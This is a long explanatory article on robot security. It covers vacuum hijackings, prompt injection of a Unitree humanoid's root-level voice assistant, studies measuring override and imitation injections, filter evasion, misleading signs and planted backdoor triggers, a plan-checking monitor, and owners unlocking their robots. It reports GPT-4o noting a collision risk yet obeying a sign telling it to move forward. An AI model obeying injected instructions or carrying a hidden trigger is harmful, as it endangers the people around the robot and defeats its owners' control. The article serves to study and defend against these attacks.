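ABC reports no injuries. Swenson described "shock" followed by something "almost like fear, disgust". The family heard a stranger, who could see them, shouting racist abuse in their living room.

The invasion of privacy could have been much worse if the intruders had watched silently instead of shouting. Swenson kept the vacuum on the same floor as the bathroom where his youngest children showered, and he was glad that the intruders had made themselves obvious. He had no way of knowing whether they had watched quietly before that evening.

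Ecovacs's safeguards against covert surveillance were weak. Paganini reports that the robots the researchers examined had no light to show when the camera or microphone was on. Some models were supposed to play a warning every five minutes while the camera was running, but an attacker with access to the robot's files could delete the warning's audio file. A stolen password and a bypassed PIN would not normally give that access, so an intruder who relied on them could probably watch silently for only a few minutes at a time. An intruder who used the Bluetooth flaws could watch silently for as long as they liked.

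The attackers apparently needed only the camera, the remote control and the speaker, and did not have to change the software or get root access. Even this superficial level of control led one family to put their vacuum in the garage for good.

Ecovacs says it emailed customers after the attacks and told them to change their passwords. Swenson had already tried that, and the intruder came back almost at once. A likely reason is that the intruder was still logged in. A new password locks out an intruder only if the server also cancels the tokens it gave out at earlier logins. Ecovacs may not have done so, since the researchers found that tokens on its servers remained even after a user deleted an account. (Buyers of second-hand Ecovacs robots face the same problem.)

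Restarting the vacuum could not have helped for long, because it reconnected to the same server. Restarting also switched Bluetooth on for another 20 minutes, which would have helped an attacker using Bluetooth.

Turning the vacuum off stopped the hijackings in Minnesota and El Paso. An owner who wants to keep using the vacuum could disconnect it from Wi-Fi and start it with its button. The app would no longer work, but this would prevent anyone from accessing the vacuum through the cloud.

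Owners can do more to protect themselves than Kaspersky's short answer, "you can't", suggests. If Ecovacs was right about password reuse, a password that Swenson used nowhere else would have kept the strangers out, despite the PIN flaw. Malwarebytes suggests covering the lens or buying a vacuum without a camera. Either would protect the family's privacy better than a PIN, although an intruder could still use the microphone, speaker and wheels of a vacuum with a covered lens. Kaspersky and Malwarebytes also recommend a guest network, but it would not have kept out Swenson's intruder, who came in through the same cloud connection that Swenson used himself.

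## Robots taken over through language

In late 2025, three researchers took over a Unitree G1 humanoid by talking to it, whereas the intruders who hijacked the Ecovacs vacuums probably needed their victims' passwords.

### A voice assistant with root access

The G1 has a voice assistant that uses ChatGPT's language model to turn spoken requests into actions, according to heise. Qu, Xu and Xiao, who had also hijacked the robot through its radio remote, found that a single sentence, spoken or typed, could make the assistant run system commands with root access.

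Prompt injection works because language models sometimes follow instructions that they should ignore. In a chatbot, the usual result is an answer that its maker wanted to prevent. The G1's model could do much more damage because Unitree had connected it to software that could run any system command as root.

Unitree gave the G1's voice assistant the highest privilege on the robot's computer, even though it listens to anyone who speaks to it. The assistant has to answer questions and make the robot wave or walk, which does not require the power to replace the robot's software. Unitree could have limited it to a fixed list of actions. A malicious sentence might then have made the G1 walk at the wrong moment, which could still hurt someone, but it would not have given a stranger control of the whole computer. Software makers usually put the tightest limits on the components most exposed to strangers,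 which is why a web browser runs each page in a restricted compartment.

UniPwn had a similar cause, a program with root authority that acted on text from a stranger. But UniPwn is straightforward to fix, because a Wi-Fi password never needs to be a command and the robot can treat everything in that field as plain text. Unitree can't fix a voice assistant by making it ignore commands, because it is supposed to find them in what it hears.

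heise describes the model as ChatGPT's, while Qu and colleagues describe an AI agent on the robot. Probably both are right, and a program on the robot sends text to a model on OpenAI's servers. In that case OpenAI could make the model harder to fool, but only Unitree could take away the assistant's root access. heise does not report whether it has.

On its own, the spoken attack requires a person or loudspeaker within earshot of the robot. Qu and colleagues removed that limit by combining the attack with the flaw in Unitree's cloud service.

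### The Shanghai demonstration

At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, researchers hijacked a commercially available humanoid robot with spoken commands. The hijacked robot then used short-range wireless communication to take over a second robot, which was not connected to the network, in a few minutes. When the researchers gave a hostile command, the robot walked up to a mannequin on the stage and struck it.

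This account is third-hand. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* quotes the website Interesting Engineering, which cites the Chinese business news service Yicai. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes Qu taking over a Unitree humanoid in front of a Yicai reporter. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qiao does not say that Qu spoke to the robot, so the report is good evidence of a fast takeover but not of one by voice.

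Xiao told Qiao that the attacker first gets control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and operates the motors directly. So the language model may have played little part in the violence. In Hamburg, the three researchers also showed a G1 punching a dummy when someone said a codeword, but they had first spent two weeks reverse-engineering the robot's control software and then altered its firmware. The codeword triggered a movement they had installed. It is unclear how much of the blow in Shanghai the researchers had prepared in the same way.

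If the report from Shanghai is accurate, one robot took over a second one months before Laflamme showed the same thing with two G1s. The attack travelled by radio, though, so it doesn't show that a takeover can spread by speech. A hijacked robot with a loudspeaker could in principle attack another by talking to it, but none of these accounts describes anyone trying that.

Robots may have such open interfaces partly because of who buys them. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots in the previous year went to research, education and consumers, and that the robots often shipped with remote login and low-level control to make debugging easier. Makers of mature products such as cars usually turn those functions off.

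### Why speech is hard to authorise

Speech makes a robot very easy to customise. An owner who would never draw a no-go zone on a map can say "stay out of the nursery while the baby is asleep". Few apps have a button for this kind of request, which combines a place with a condition.

When an owner taps a button in an app, the command arrives with a token that shows which account sent it. DJI's server received this information but failed to use it properly. A spoken sentence carries no proof of who is speaking. It could come from the owner, a child, a visitor, a television, or someone shouting through the letterbox. On many robots, separate software first converts speech into text, which removes the sound of the voice, so the language model receives the same words whoever spoke them.

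A manufacturer could have the robot check that a voice belongs to one of its owners before passing anything to the model. That would stop many casual intruders, though a recording or a cloned voice might get past this check.

Even a robot that knew who was speaking would have to work out whether that person was allowed to make the request. A six-year-old should be able to ask for a story but not for the front door to be opened. With an app, the maker can attach a permission to each button. But people can phrase the same spoken request in endless ways, so a robot has to interpret the sentence before it can check the permission. The language model usually does the interpreting, and the attacker is trying to mislead that same model.

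A genuine owner can also pass on somebody else's instruction without knowing it. If the owner asks a robot to read a letter aloud, the model receives the letter's text as well as the request. Recognising the owner's voice does not protect against an instruction in the letter.

Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes RoboPAIR, an automated attack that in 2024 got past the safeguards of three robot systems in every trial. One of the systems was on Unitree's Go2. Later studies measured how much the result depends on the model, the channel and the defence.

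### Five models and a simulated robot

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested prompt injection on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot ran ROS 2, free software that many robots use to pass messages between their parts. A language model read an instruction, such as one on an object's label, and chose a movement. The robot was supposed to go to zone A, and the attack succeeded if injected text made it go to zone B.

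Dorzhiev used three injected texts. One directly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The other two imitated the formatting that distinguishes a system's own messages from a user's. Each of five models received each text 100 times. The table lists the models in order of size, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

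| Model | Size | Open override | First imitation | Second imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | About 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284, of which about 13 active at a time | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama obeyed every injected command, while its smaller relative completely resisted one kind, so a bigger model was not always safer. But size may still make a difference, because Dorzhiev tested only one model of each size, and the models also differed in their training and in the companies that ran them.

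Dorzhiev suspects that training made Qwen and the smaller Llama less likely to follow prompts with wording common in attacks, such as requests to ignore instructions. That would explain why they resisted the open override but not the two imitations, though the study did not test this.

The hundred runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Dorzhiev set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so repeating the same text mostly produced the same result. A score of 100% shows that one particular text worked reliably, but it is little evidence about other texts. The repetition did matter for DeepSeek. The second imitation had appeared to work every time in a sample of five runs, but it worked in only 61 of 100. Fifteen of the failures were timeouts, so the attack succeeded in about 72% of the runs that produced an answer.

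Dorzhiev also tested the attack through speech. A computer-generated voice read out the three texts, software transcribed them, and DeepSeek received each transcript 30 times. The attack succeeded in 89 of the 90 runs, and the other timed out. One transcript had a word error rate above 90%, but the model still identified the intended destination. A robot that often mishears people may therefore still be vulnerable to spoken attacks. Each text had only one recording and one transcript, so the study did not test different rooms, voices or background noise.

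In another test, Dorzhiev faked the readings from the robot's distance sensor. Software turned these into a written description of nearby obstacles, and the model acted on the false description in all 90 runs. An attacker who can insert false readings could also send movement commands directly, so the false readings give them no extra control, but they could hide the attack because the robot's records would show it stopping for an obstacle.

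All of this took place in simulation, without the extra safety filters that a company might put around a commercial model.

### What a filter can stop

The same study includes a filter that checks each message before it reaches the robot's model. The filter first compares the message with a list of suspicious words and patterns. It also rejects any message that mentions both zones. If a message looks suspicious for some other reason, a second language model classifies it as malicious or not.

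The filter stopped every attack of the kinds it was built to detect. Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each disguise 30 times. Of these 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) succeeded.

The one-in-ten average mostly reflects which disguises Dorzhiev happened to include, so it is not the chance that a given disguised attack will succeed. Fourteen of the disguises never got through the filter, and three passed it but did not fool the robot's model. Of the other two, one worked in all 30 attempts and the other in 28 of 30. An attacker who found either of them could reuse it with almost complete success.

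The second language model played no part in these failures, because both successful disguises passed the word-list check and the filter therefore never sent them to it. Sending every message to the second model might catch more attacks, but it would slow the robot's responses and rely on a model with known weaknesses. Dorzhiev used the smaller Llama as the judge, and that model had obeyed both imitations in every run when it controlled the robot. It might do better as a judge, since judging a message is a different task from obeying it, but its earlier failures are a reason for doubt.

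Much of the filter's protection came from the rule against mentioning both zones, which suits a robot with only two destinations. In a home, a harmless command can name two places, such as "take this cup from the kitchen to the bedroom". The filter raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone. Even for commands of that type, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

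### Misleading signs

A robot with a camera can also receive instructions in writing. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together. They searched automatically for wording and colours that worked well, then tested the signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

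In three simulated or photographic tasks, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide what to do in traffic, and another drone had to pick out a particular police car. The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robotic vehicle, which should have stopped for an obstacle. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the choice the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the cases are scenes the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

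| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often made the wrong choice even without a sign, and in the driving task the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to its better reading, which suggests that improving a robot's reading could also make it easier to hijack.

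In one case with the real vehicle, GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still told the vehicle to move forward because the sign suggested that this was safe.

A sign's words mattered more than its appearance, but appearance could also make a large difference. On the landing task, only 6% of signs with poorly chosen words misled GPT-4o. Better words in black and white raised this to 26%, and better colours raised it to 73%. The researchers do not fully understand why appearance matters, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand the sign that misleads the robot.

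These attackers had the considerable advantage of knowing the designers' instructions to the model and being able to try out signs on the same model beforehand. The percentages for the real vehicle are based on photographs from its camera, not on actual crashes. The study did not test any consumer robots. A vacuum that uses its camera only to avoid socks and chair legs does not need to read signs. A humanoid that can read a recipe or a parcel label is closer to what the study tested.

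Burbano and colleagues discuss two obvious defences, but they did not test any. A robot could accept instructions only from people it can authenticate. They think this could work in a household, where few people need to be trusted, but not on a public street, where a car may have to follow instructions from an unfamiliar road worker. Alternatively, a robot could ignore all written text, but this would make it useless for some of the jobs that justify having such a model.

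A household robot could read text without treating it as an instruction. It could tell its owner what is written on a note on the fridge, then wait for the owner to ask for something. That rule would be hard to enforce because a letter can mislead a robot that is only reading it aloud. UC Santa Cruz reports that the researchers plan to work on authenticating written instructions and checking that they fit the robot's mission.

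### Planted triggers

In the attacks described so far, the attackers left the models intact and changed only their spoken or written input. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) changed part of the AI itself before the robot went into use. They work at Binghamton University in New York State and presented the attack in 2026 at IROS, a major robotics conference.

Robot makers can adapt a general language model to household tasks by tuning a small set of additional values, without changing the main model. The Binghamton researchers assumed that an attacker either does this tuning or supplies the examples for it. The attacker can then plant a trigger word that makes the robot follow a harmful plan.

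They tested seven models with two triggers each. The triggers worked between 97.3% and 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the tampered models avoided the harmful plans at least 99.4% of the time. In a household simulator, five of the tampered models completed tasks such as reading a book or turning on a light about as often as clean ones. Llama 2, for example, averaged 70.7% with the tampering and 68.8% without it. Results for single tasks varied widely, but a maker who tested the robot on ordinary chores could not have detected the tampering from the averages.

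An attacker can plant many triggers at once. With 20 trigger words, even the least reliable worked 98.1% of the time, and other words set off the harmful plan in only 1.6% of cases. The researchers had to select the trigger words carefully. When they chose ten by simpler methods, unrelated words set off the harmful behaviour up to 72% of the time, and an owner would soon have noticed something was wrong.

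The researchers then asked a real robot arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple, and included a trigger word in the request. The robot put the apple on a cutting board and picked up a toy knife, but its plan ended with cutting a toy hand instead of the apple. This single demonstration with toys shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but not that a commercial kitchen robot would, since it might have separate limits on its movements that apply regardless of the plan.

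A trigger word works only if someone has already planted it in the robot's language model, so the attack is harder than the headline of DeGeurin (2026), *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, makes it sound. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, argues that such planting is realistic because many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, quotes him warning against "untrusted third-party AI resources". An intruder with root access could also plant a trigger later, in a model that runs on the robot.

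The attacker also has to get the trigger into a request. A voice interface makes this easier, because anyone within earshot of the robot can say the trigger aloud. However, speech recognition may transcribe it incorrectly, which would probably stop it from working. In Dorzhiev's test, DeepSeek could infer the meaning of a badly transcribed sentence, but a trigger is often a made-up word with no meaning to infer.

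*Silent Sabotage* (Yang, 2026) describes an attack that needs no spoken trigger. The trigger is a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions. The attacker tampers with the instructions that the model receives, which could make the robot stop suddenly or collide with something. In simulation, the attack succeeded nearly every time. A speech filter would find nothing suspicious, because the owner's request would be genuine and the robot would trigger the attack by doing its job.

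### Checking the plan

A defence that checks the robot's plan could catch harmful behaviour whether it came from a spoken sentence, a sign or a planted trigger. Several of the same Binghamton researchers developed such a defence in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). It uses a second language model to judge a plan before the robot completes it.

Each step of a harmful plan can look harmless on its own. In one example, a robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away, with ordinary chores in between. PROTEA therefore checks the plan step by step and records where objects are and what has happened to them. It also removes irrelevant objects from the description of the home, so there is less to track. If a step looks malicious, the robot stops and makes a new plan.

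To test this, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour, such as creating fire hazards, poisoning and harming animals. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models acted as judges. The researchers compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan once.

With the simpler method, the judges differed enormously. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the malicious plans and GPT-4o-mini caught 94%, while Mixtral caught 53% and Phi-4 only 51%. PROTEA helped the weaker judges, especially with harmful steps that were far apart. It did not help the stronger ones:

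| Judge | Malicious plans caught, whole plan at once | Malicious plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, whole plan at once | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

These three judges caught about as many malicious plans as before but raised many more false alarms, which seem to have come from looking at one step at a time. They flagged a robot for approaching a bin before it had thrown anything away, and classed wasteful actions, such as discarding clean towels, as malicious. The elaborate version of the defence is therefore useful mainly when the judge is weak, and a maker who can afford a strong judge would do better with the simple version.

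False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than these figures suggest, because almost every plan there is harmless. Assuming for illustration that the test contained equal numbers of harmless and malicious plans, the simple method would have stopped about 3% of the harmless plans and PROTEA about 28%, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. For a robot that does ten jobs a day, that would mean about one false alarm every three days with the simple method and nearly three a day with PROTEA. Few owners would leave a safeguard switched on if it interrupted the robot that often.

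The test also does not show PROTEA stopping the toy-knife attack, because the researchers inserted the harmful steps into the plans themselves instead of using plans from a model with a planted trigger. They used a real robot only to show that a harmful plan could work, and the robot threw away the medicine.

Checking the plan still has an advantage over checking the sentence, because the judge receives a list of simple actions and objects, which leaves an attacker little room to insert text that would fool it. But the judge must be trustworthy. If a maker gets both the planner and the judge from the same careless supplier, someone could have tampered with both.

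A plan also doesn't show who asked for it. Suppose a stranger calls through the letterbox and tells a robot to bring the car keys to the front door. The robot would break nothing and hurt nobody, and its plan could be the same as if the owner had asked for the keys on a normal morning. The judges in the PROTEA study found the loss of keys, wallets and phones the hardest kind of harm to recognise, even though the robot there was throwing them away.

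## Owners who unlock their own robots

Many people who look for flaws in a robot own it and want it to do something its maker has blocked. They often need root access, as an intruder does, and makers seldom provide it. When a maker fixes a flaw that gives root access, the owner may gain or lose, depending partly on whether the lock was meant to keep strangers out of the robot or mainly to protect the maker's prices or trade secrets.

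### The G1 Air's disabled movements

Unitree sells the Air, a cheaper version of its G1 humanoid, with software that prevents certain complex movements. Qu and colleagues write that Unitree "deliberately disabled" these movements.

To restore the movements, the researchers first had to understand the robot's control program, which Unitree had scrambled. According to heise, the program ran on a virtual machine, a simulated processor with about 80 custom instructions, used only to make the program hard to read. The researchers decoded it in two weeks, which let them unlock the movements and add the codeword punches they showed in Hamburg.

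The lock on the movements probably protects Unitree's prices, since Unitree disabled them on the cheaper version of the G1. If it thought them too dangerous, it could have left them out of every G1. The scrambling protects trade secrets, since a competitor would want to know how Unitree keeps a humanoid balanced.

The lock gave bystanders some protection by accident, because few pranksters would spend two weeks decoding a program. But a lock designed to protect bystanders would limit how hard or fast any G1 can swing its arm, whatever its owner paid. Qu and colleagues concluded that Unitree had put its intellectual property ahead of its users. The lack of encryption on the G1's radio remote supports their conclusion.

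### Free programming for the Go1

Unitree's Go1 robot dog started at $2,700, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Unitree's Go1 Robot Dog Looks Pretty Great, Costs Just USD 2700*. Unitree said that only the much more expensive EDU edition would work with its software kit for writing programs for the dog.

Andreas Makris, who later found UniPwn and the Yarbo flaws, wrote a free kit that works on every version of Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Owners can use it to make the dog walk or do push-ups, or to set the position and force of a single leg, according to Hackaday's *Robodog Goes Free Thanks To Unofficial SDK* (2023). The simple commands already worked on the cheaper versions, so what the kit added was control of individual legs. Unitree had protected this with an encrypted checksum, and the forum post *Low Level hacked support for non EDU Unitree go1 dogs* celebrated the end of an "artificial pay for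 play limitation".

This lock protected almost nothing but prices. That isn't necessarily bad for buyers, because the profit on an expensive edition may help a company sell a basic one cheaply. If every laboratory bought the basic dog and unlocked it, Unitree might raise the dog's price.

But paying customers also got safety features that the free kit lacked. In *free dog sdk*, Makris, writing as Bin4ry, asked other programmers to add these features and warned that owners might break the robot dog by using the kit. He advised owners to lay the dog on its back before trying the leg commands.

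The kit could also connect to the dog through the dog's own Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a publicly known default password. Makris's kit did not create this weakness, but a stranger within range could have used the kit to run the same programs on a dog whose owner had never changed the password.

### Valetudo and the vacuum's own cloud

Owners of robot vacuums often want less involvement from the maker. Valetudo is a free program, written by one developer, that lets a vacuum work without sending anything to the maker's servers. Valetudo's *Supported Robots* lists 48 models under ten brands, including Dreame, Xiaomi and Roborock.

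Valetudo leaves most of the maker's software in place. That software still drives the wheels, builds the map and recognises obstacles, but it now communicates with Valetudo, which runs on the vacuum's own computer and imitates the maker's cloud. The owner opens a web page on a phone or computer at home to start the vacuum or draw no-go zones, and can also connect the vacuum to Home Assistant. Obstacle avoidance with a camera still works because the vacuum already did that itself, as waiting for a distant server to identify each object would take too long.

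Installing Valetudo requires root access. Someone first has to find a flaw that allows changes to the vacuum's storage, then make the access survive a restart, and finally stop the maker's software from contacting the cloud. Dennis Giese, who had also exposed the Ecovacs flaws, found ways into the supported models. The physical work varies a great deal:

| Vacuum | What the owner needs |
|---|---|
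| Roborock S5, or a Xiaomi V1 made before March 2020 | A laptop |
| Xiaomi Vacuum-Mop P | A laptop and a USB cable; sometimes the battery has to come out |
| Most Dreame models | An adapter, usually a small circuit board, and almost no disassembly |
| Roborock S4 and S6, or a later Xiaomi V1 | Full disassembly |

Most of these methods put other owners at little risk because they require a cable or a screwdriver and can't be carried out over the internet. They could still help a former partner or a dishonest seller. On many models the warranty seals stay intact, so someone buying a vacuum second-hand can't rely on them to show whether its software has been changed.

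Makers have tightened their locks. Roborock introduced signed firmware with the S6 in 2019, along with signed settings that enforce region locks, according to yduf's *Roomba like Robots*. Signed firmware protects the buyer from altered updates. A region lock stops people from using a vacuum outside the market where the maker sold it, which mostly helps the maker charge different prices in different countries.

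Valetudo's developer refuses to help owners bypass region locks. Valetudo's *Frequently asked questions* argues that the program helps makers' sales, because some people buy a vacuum only if it can run Valetudo, whereas undermining regional prices would give companies a reason to shut the project down. The developer gives no figures to support the claim about sales, but the argument about regional prices doesn't depend on them.

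Several Dreame vacuums have secure boot, which checks at startup that the software comes from the maker. Determined owners have still got past the check to run Valetudo, but only because Giese found further flaws. Unlocking a single vacuum sometimes requires several of these flaws.

Hobbyists who rely on security flaws to unlock their robots have a reason to keep a flaw secret until their method is ready. Once they publish the method, the maker usually fixes the flaw, and newer models become harder or impossible to unlock. But while the flaw stays secret, everyone else who owns the same vacuum is left with the flaw and no fix. Valetudo's developer recognises this problem and thinks connected devices should be secure for ordinary users. The developer calls accidental hackability an inefficient "band-aid" and would prefer a law requiring companies to sell devices that can work without the maker's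 cloud.

Unlocking also has serious drawbacks. A mistake during installation can permanently disable the vacuum. The maker's app stops working, and Valetudo's developer warns that the original software cannot be restored. The vacuum also stops taking updates directly from the maker because, according to Valetudo's update page, they would remove the owner's root access. The owner becomes responsible for installing security fixes.

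A vacuum running Valetudo is probably still safer from distant attackers, because it never contacts the maker's cloud. The intruders in the Ecovacs case and the researchers who reached the Romo and the Shark all went through that cloud. The vacuum may be less safe from someone already on the home network, especially if the owner forgets to install updates. Valetudo's web page does not support HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites use, so a secure Wi-Fi network matters more.

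### Update files that anyone can alter

In February 2026, Makris and AHA! published CVE-2026-1442, a flaw that lets outsiders alter Unitree's update files. Owners and attackers could use it equally well.

Unitree encrypts each update with a key that also decrypts it. The robot has to decrypt the update, so its software must contain everything needed to make the key. Anyone who extracts that material can decrypt an official update, change it and encrypt it again. The update file also contains a checksum, but this mainly detects accidental damage, since anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one.

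A digital signature would solve this because it uses two keys. The maker keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and the robot has only a public key, which can check them. Someone who takes the robot apart therefore cannot find the key needed to forge an update. AHA! recommends this method, which Roborock had adopted years earlier.

Without signatures, a Unitree robot can't distinguish the company's firmware from a file made by "an attacker or hobbyist", as AHA! puts it. A hobbyist might use custom firmware to remove an unwanted feature or find out what the robot sends to China, but an attacker could use it to destroy the robot, add hidden functions or install a backdoor that survives later updates.

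An attacker needs a way to get the altered file onto the robot. AHA! rated the severity 7.8 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker has local access and that a user does something to help. Plausible victims include an owner who wants an unlocked robot and installs a file that a stranger posted on a forum, and someone who buys a used robot whose seller has altered its software. In either case, the software could look like an official version.

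AHA! suspects that every current Unitree robot has the flaw, but this isn't certain. The entry kept by NIST, the US standards agency, repeats the suspicion but names only seven versions of the Go1 and Go2 dogs, and no humanoids.

AHA! and Makris published the flaw, along with a tool for altering the files, without telling Unitree. AHA! explained that the company had been hostile to such reports in the past. Makris had good reason to think so after UniPwn, but the explanation was somewhat out of date. Unitree had opened its Security Response Center in November 2025, six weeks before Makris took the flaw to AHA!, and was already working with Laflamme on the Go2. Contacting the center first would have taken very little effort.

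If Unitree starts signing its firmware, hobbyists will lose this method of access when attackers do, unless the company also lets owners approve software with their own keys.

### A vacuum that stopped working after its owner blocked its data

Makers can undo an owner's changes. Yarbo's updates, for example, restored the old root password. A maker with remote access could also switch the robot off.

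The best-known case involves an iLife A11, a $300 robot vacuum. Its owner, an engineer named Harishankar, noticed that it constantly sent data to its maker, so he blocked the servers that received the data but not the ones that delivered updates. A few days later the vacuum would not start. The service centre found nothing wrong and sent it back, and it worked for a few days before failing again. This happened several times until the centre refused to repair it again because the warranty had run out. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that Harishankar then took the vacuum apart and found a command in its records, logged at the exact time it had stopped working. He reversed the command and the vacuum started again.

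The vacuum had a remote access program that let the maker run any command on it, according to 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him*. The vacuum had also sent the household's Wi-Fi password to the maker unencrypted. The maker had disclosed that the vacuum mapped rooms, but not that the company could disable it.

All of this comes from Harishankar, and Tom's Hardware includes no comment from the maker. The pattern of failures supports his account, since the service centre reset the software and used a network with nothing blocked. But he could not tell whether someone had shut down the vacuum to punish him or an automatic system had done so because it had stopped reporting. One reader of the article suggested that a company might want such a system for safety, to monitor ageing machines it might be liable for. That would be a better justification if the company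 had told the owner, or at least its own service centre, about the system.

Harishankar also hadn't modified the vacuum when it first failed, and had only changed his home network's settings. So the case is evidence that a maker can disable a robot whose owner stops it from sending data, but not that makers seek out and disable unlocked robots. Valetudo's developer says companies have also disabled connected devices because of international sanctions, but doesn't name any. An owner who has already installed Valetudo faces less risk because the vacuum no longer receives commands from the maker.

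### Arguments for locked robots

Makers can introduce flaws in any feature that lets people modify a robot. One example is the Go2 flaw that will probably remain in the EDU edition. Most owners will never need root access.

However, most of the attacks described so far used features the makers themselves needed. Strangers could get into Yarbo's mowers through the company's maintenance login, and into Shark's vacuums through its cloud, although neither company had given owners root access. An unlocking method that works only with a cable adds little to those risks, but a programming channel open to anyone on the network is much harder to defend.

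A locked robot is also more predictable. Its maker can test one version of the software and know that the same version is running in thousands of homes, while nobody may have tested an owner's changes. The free Go1 kit, for example, lacks safety features. The best reply is that the most important limits should not depend on software. A mower with a hard-wired emergency stop can still be stopped whatever software its owner installs. But many robots lack such protection, so this argument for locks is strong for a 41-kilogram humanoid and weak for a vacuum a tenth of that weight.

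If a modified robot knocks somebody down, it is less clear who pays than with a locked robot, where the injured person at least knows which company to ask. The maker will blame the owner's software, the owner may blame the maker's, and the person who wrote the free program has probably disclaimed responsibility, as both Makris and Valetudo's developer do.

An owner who knowingly changes a robot could reasonably accept responsibility for the results, as someone does when they fit different brakes to a car. The robot could record the change so that a court can see what software was running. EU law can already treat a business as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and resells it. Locks don't always make it clear who is to blame, either. Ecovacs attributed the 2024 hijackings to its customers' passwords, although its own PIN check had also failed.

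### Arguments for open robots

Harishankar's vacuum would have been useless if he had not gained access to its software. Volunteers have also improved robots that manufacturers neglected. Dreame never released a firmware update for its D9 Pro, so volunteers adapted the software of the ordinary D9, and Valetudo's developer calls the result a huge improvement.

Few people can do this, though. Installing Valetudo requires some knowledge of Linux, and someone who only wants a working vacuum would gain more from a maker that repairs it properly. That is a reason to require better service from makers, but it doesn't help an owner whose maker has already refused to make the repair.

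The privacy argument is stronger, because data that never leaves the house can't leak from a company's server. An owner with Valetudo would not have had to rely on DJI's broker to check who owned each vacuum. A maker could let the robot work entirely over the home network, which would provide much of this protection without giving anyone root access. Valetudo's developer advises newcomers to see what the maker offers first, since many new vacuums support Matter. The owner would still have to trust the maker about what else the vacuum sends.

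Independent inspection matters for that reason. Harishankar discovered where his Wi-Fi password was going only because he could look inside his robot. Defenders of locks can answer that Giese, Makris and others have found plenty of flaws in locked robots, and that openness also helps criminals. But a criminal needs to find only one flaw, whereas checking a maker's promise may require examining the whole system. Yarbo's owners can't examine the whole system to check on the maintenance tunnel.

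An open robot can remain useful after its maker stops supporting it. A vacuum that depends on the cloud may lose its map and schedule when the company closes its servers, but one with Valetudo keeps working. However, nobody will be fixing the old firmware, and an abandoned robot with known flaws could become part of a botnet. Keeping it off the internet reduces that danger considerably. Valetudo depends on one person and could itself be abandoned, although its licence allows others to continue the work.

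### What American copyright law allows

In the United States, an owner can break copyright law by removing a software lock even if they copy nothing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for legitimate uses that this ban would harm, as described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

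No exemption is specific to robots, so owners must rely on broader ones. One covers the maintenance and repair of consumer devices, according to NTIA, a federal agency the Copyright Office must consult. Harishankar's repair would have fit it well if he had done the work in the United States. The G1 Air was not broken, so unlocking its extra movements would be hard to describe as repair. Installing Valetudo on a working vacuum probably isn't repair either, but the case for calling it repair would be stronger if the vacuum had stopped working after the maker closed its servers.

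The "jailbreaking" exemption seems closer to what these owners want, since it lets people run software the maker has not approved. But it covers only certain devices, which the law firm Finnegan lists as smartphones, tablets and similar portable computers, smart TVs, voice assistants, and routers and other network devices. The owner of a talking desk robot might argue that it is a voice assistant, but it would be harder to fit a robot dog into any of these categories.

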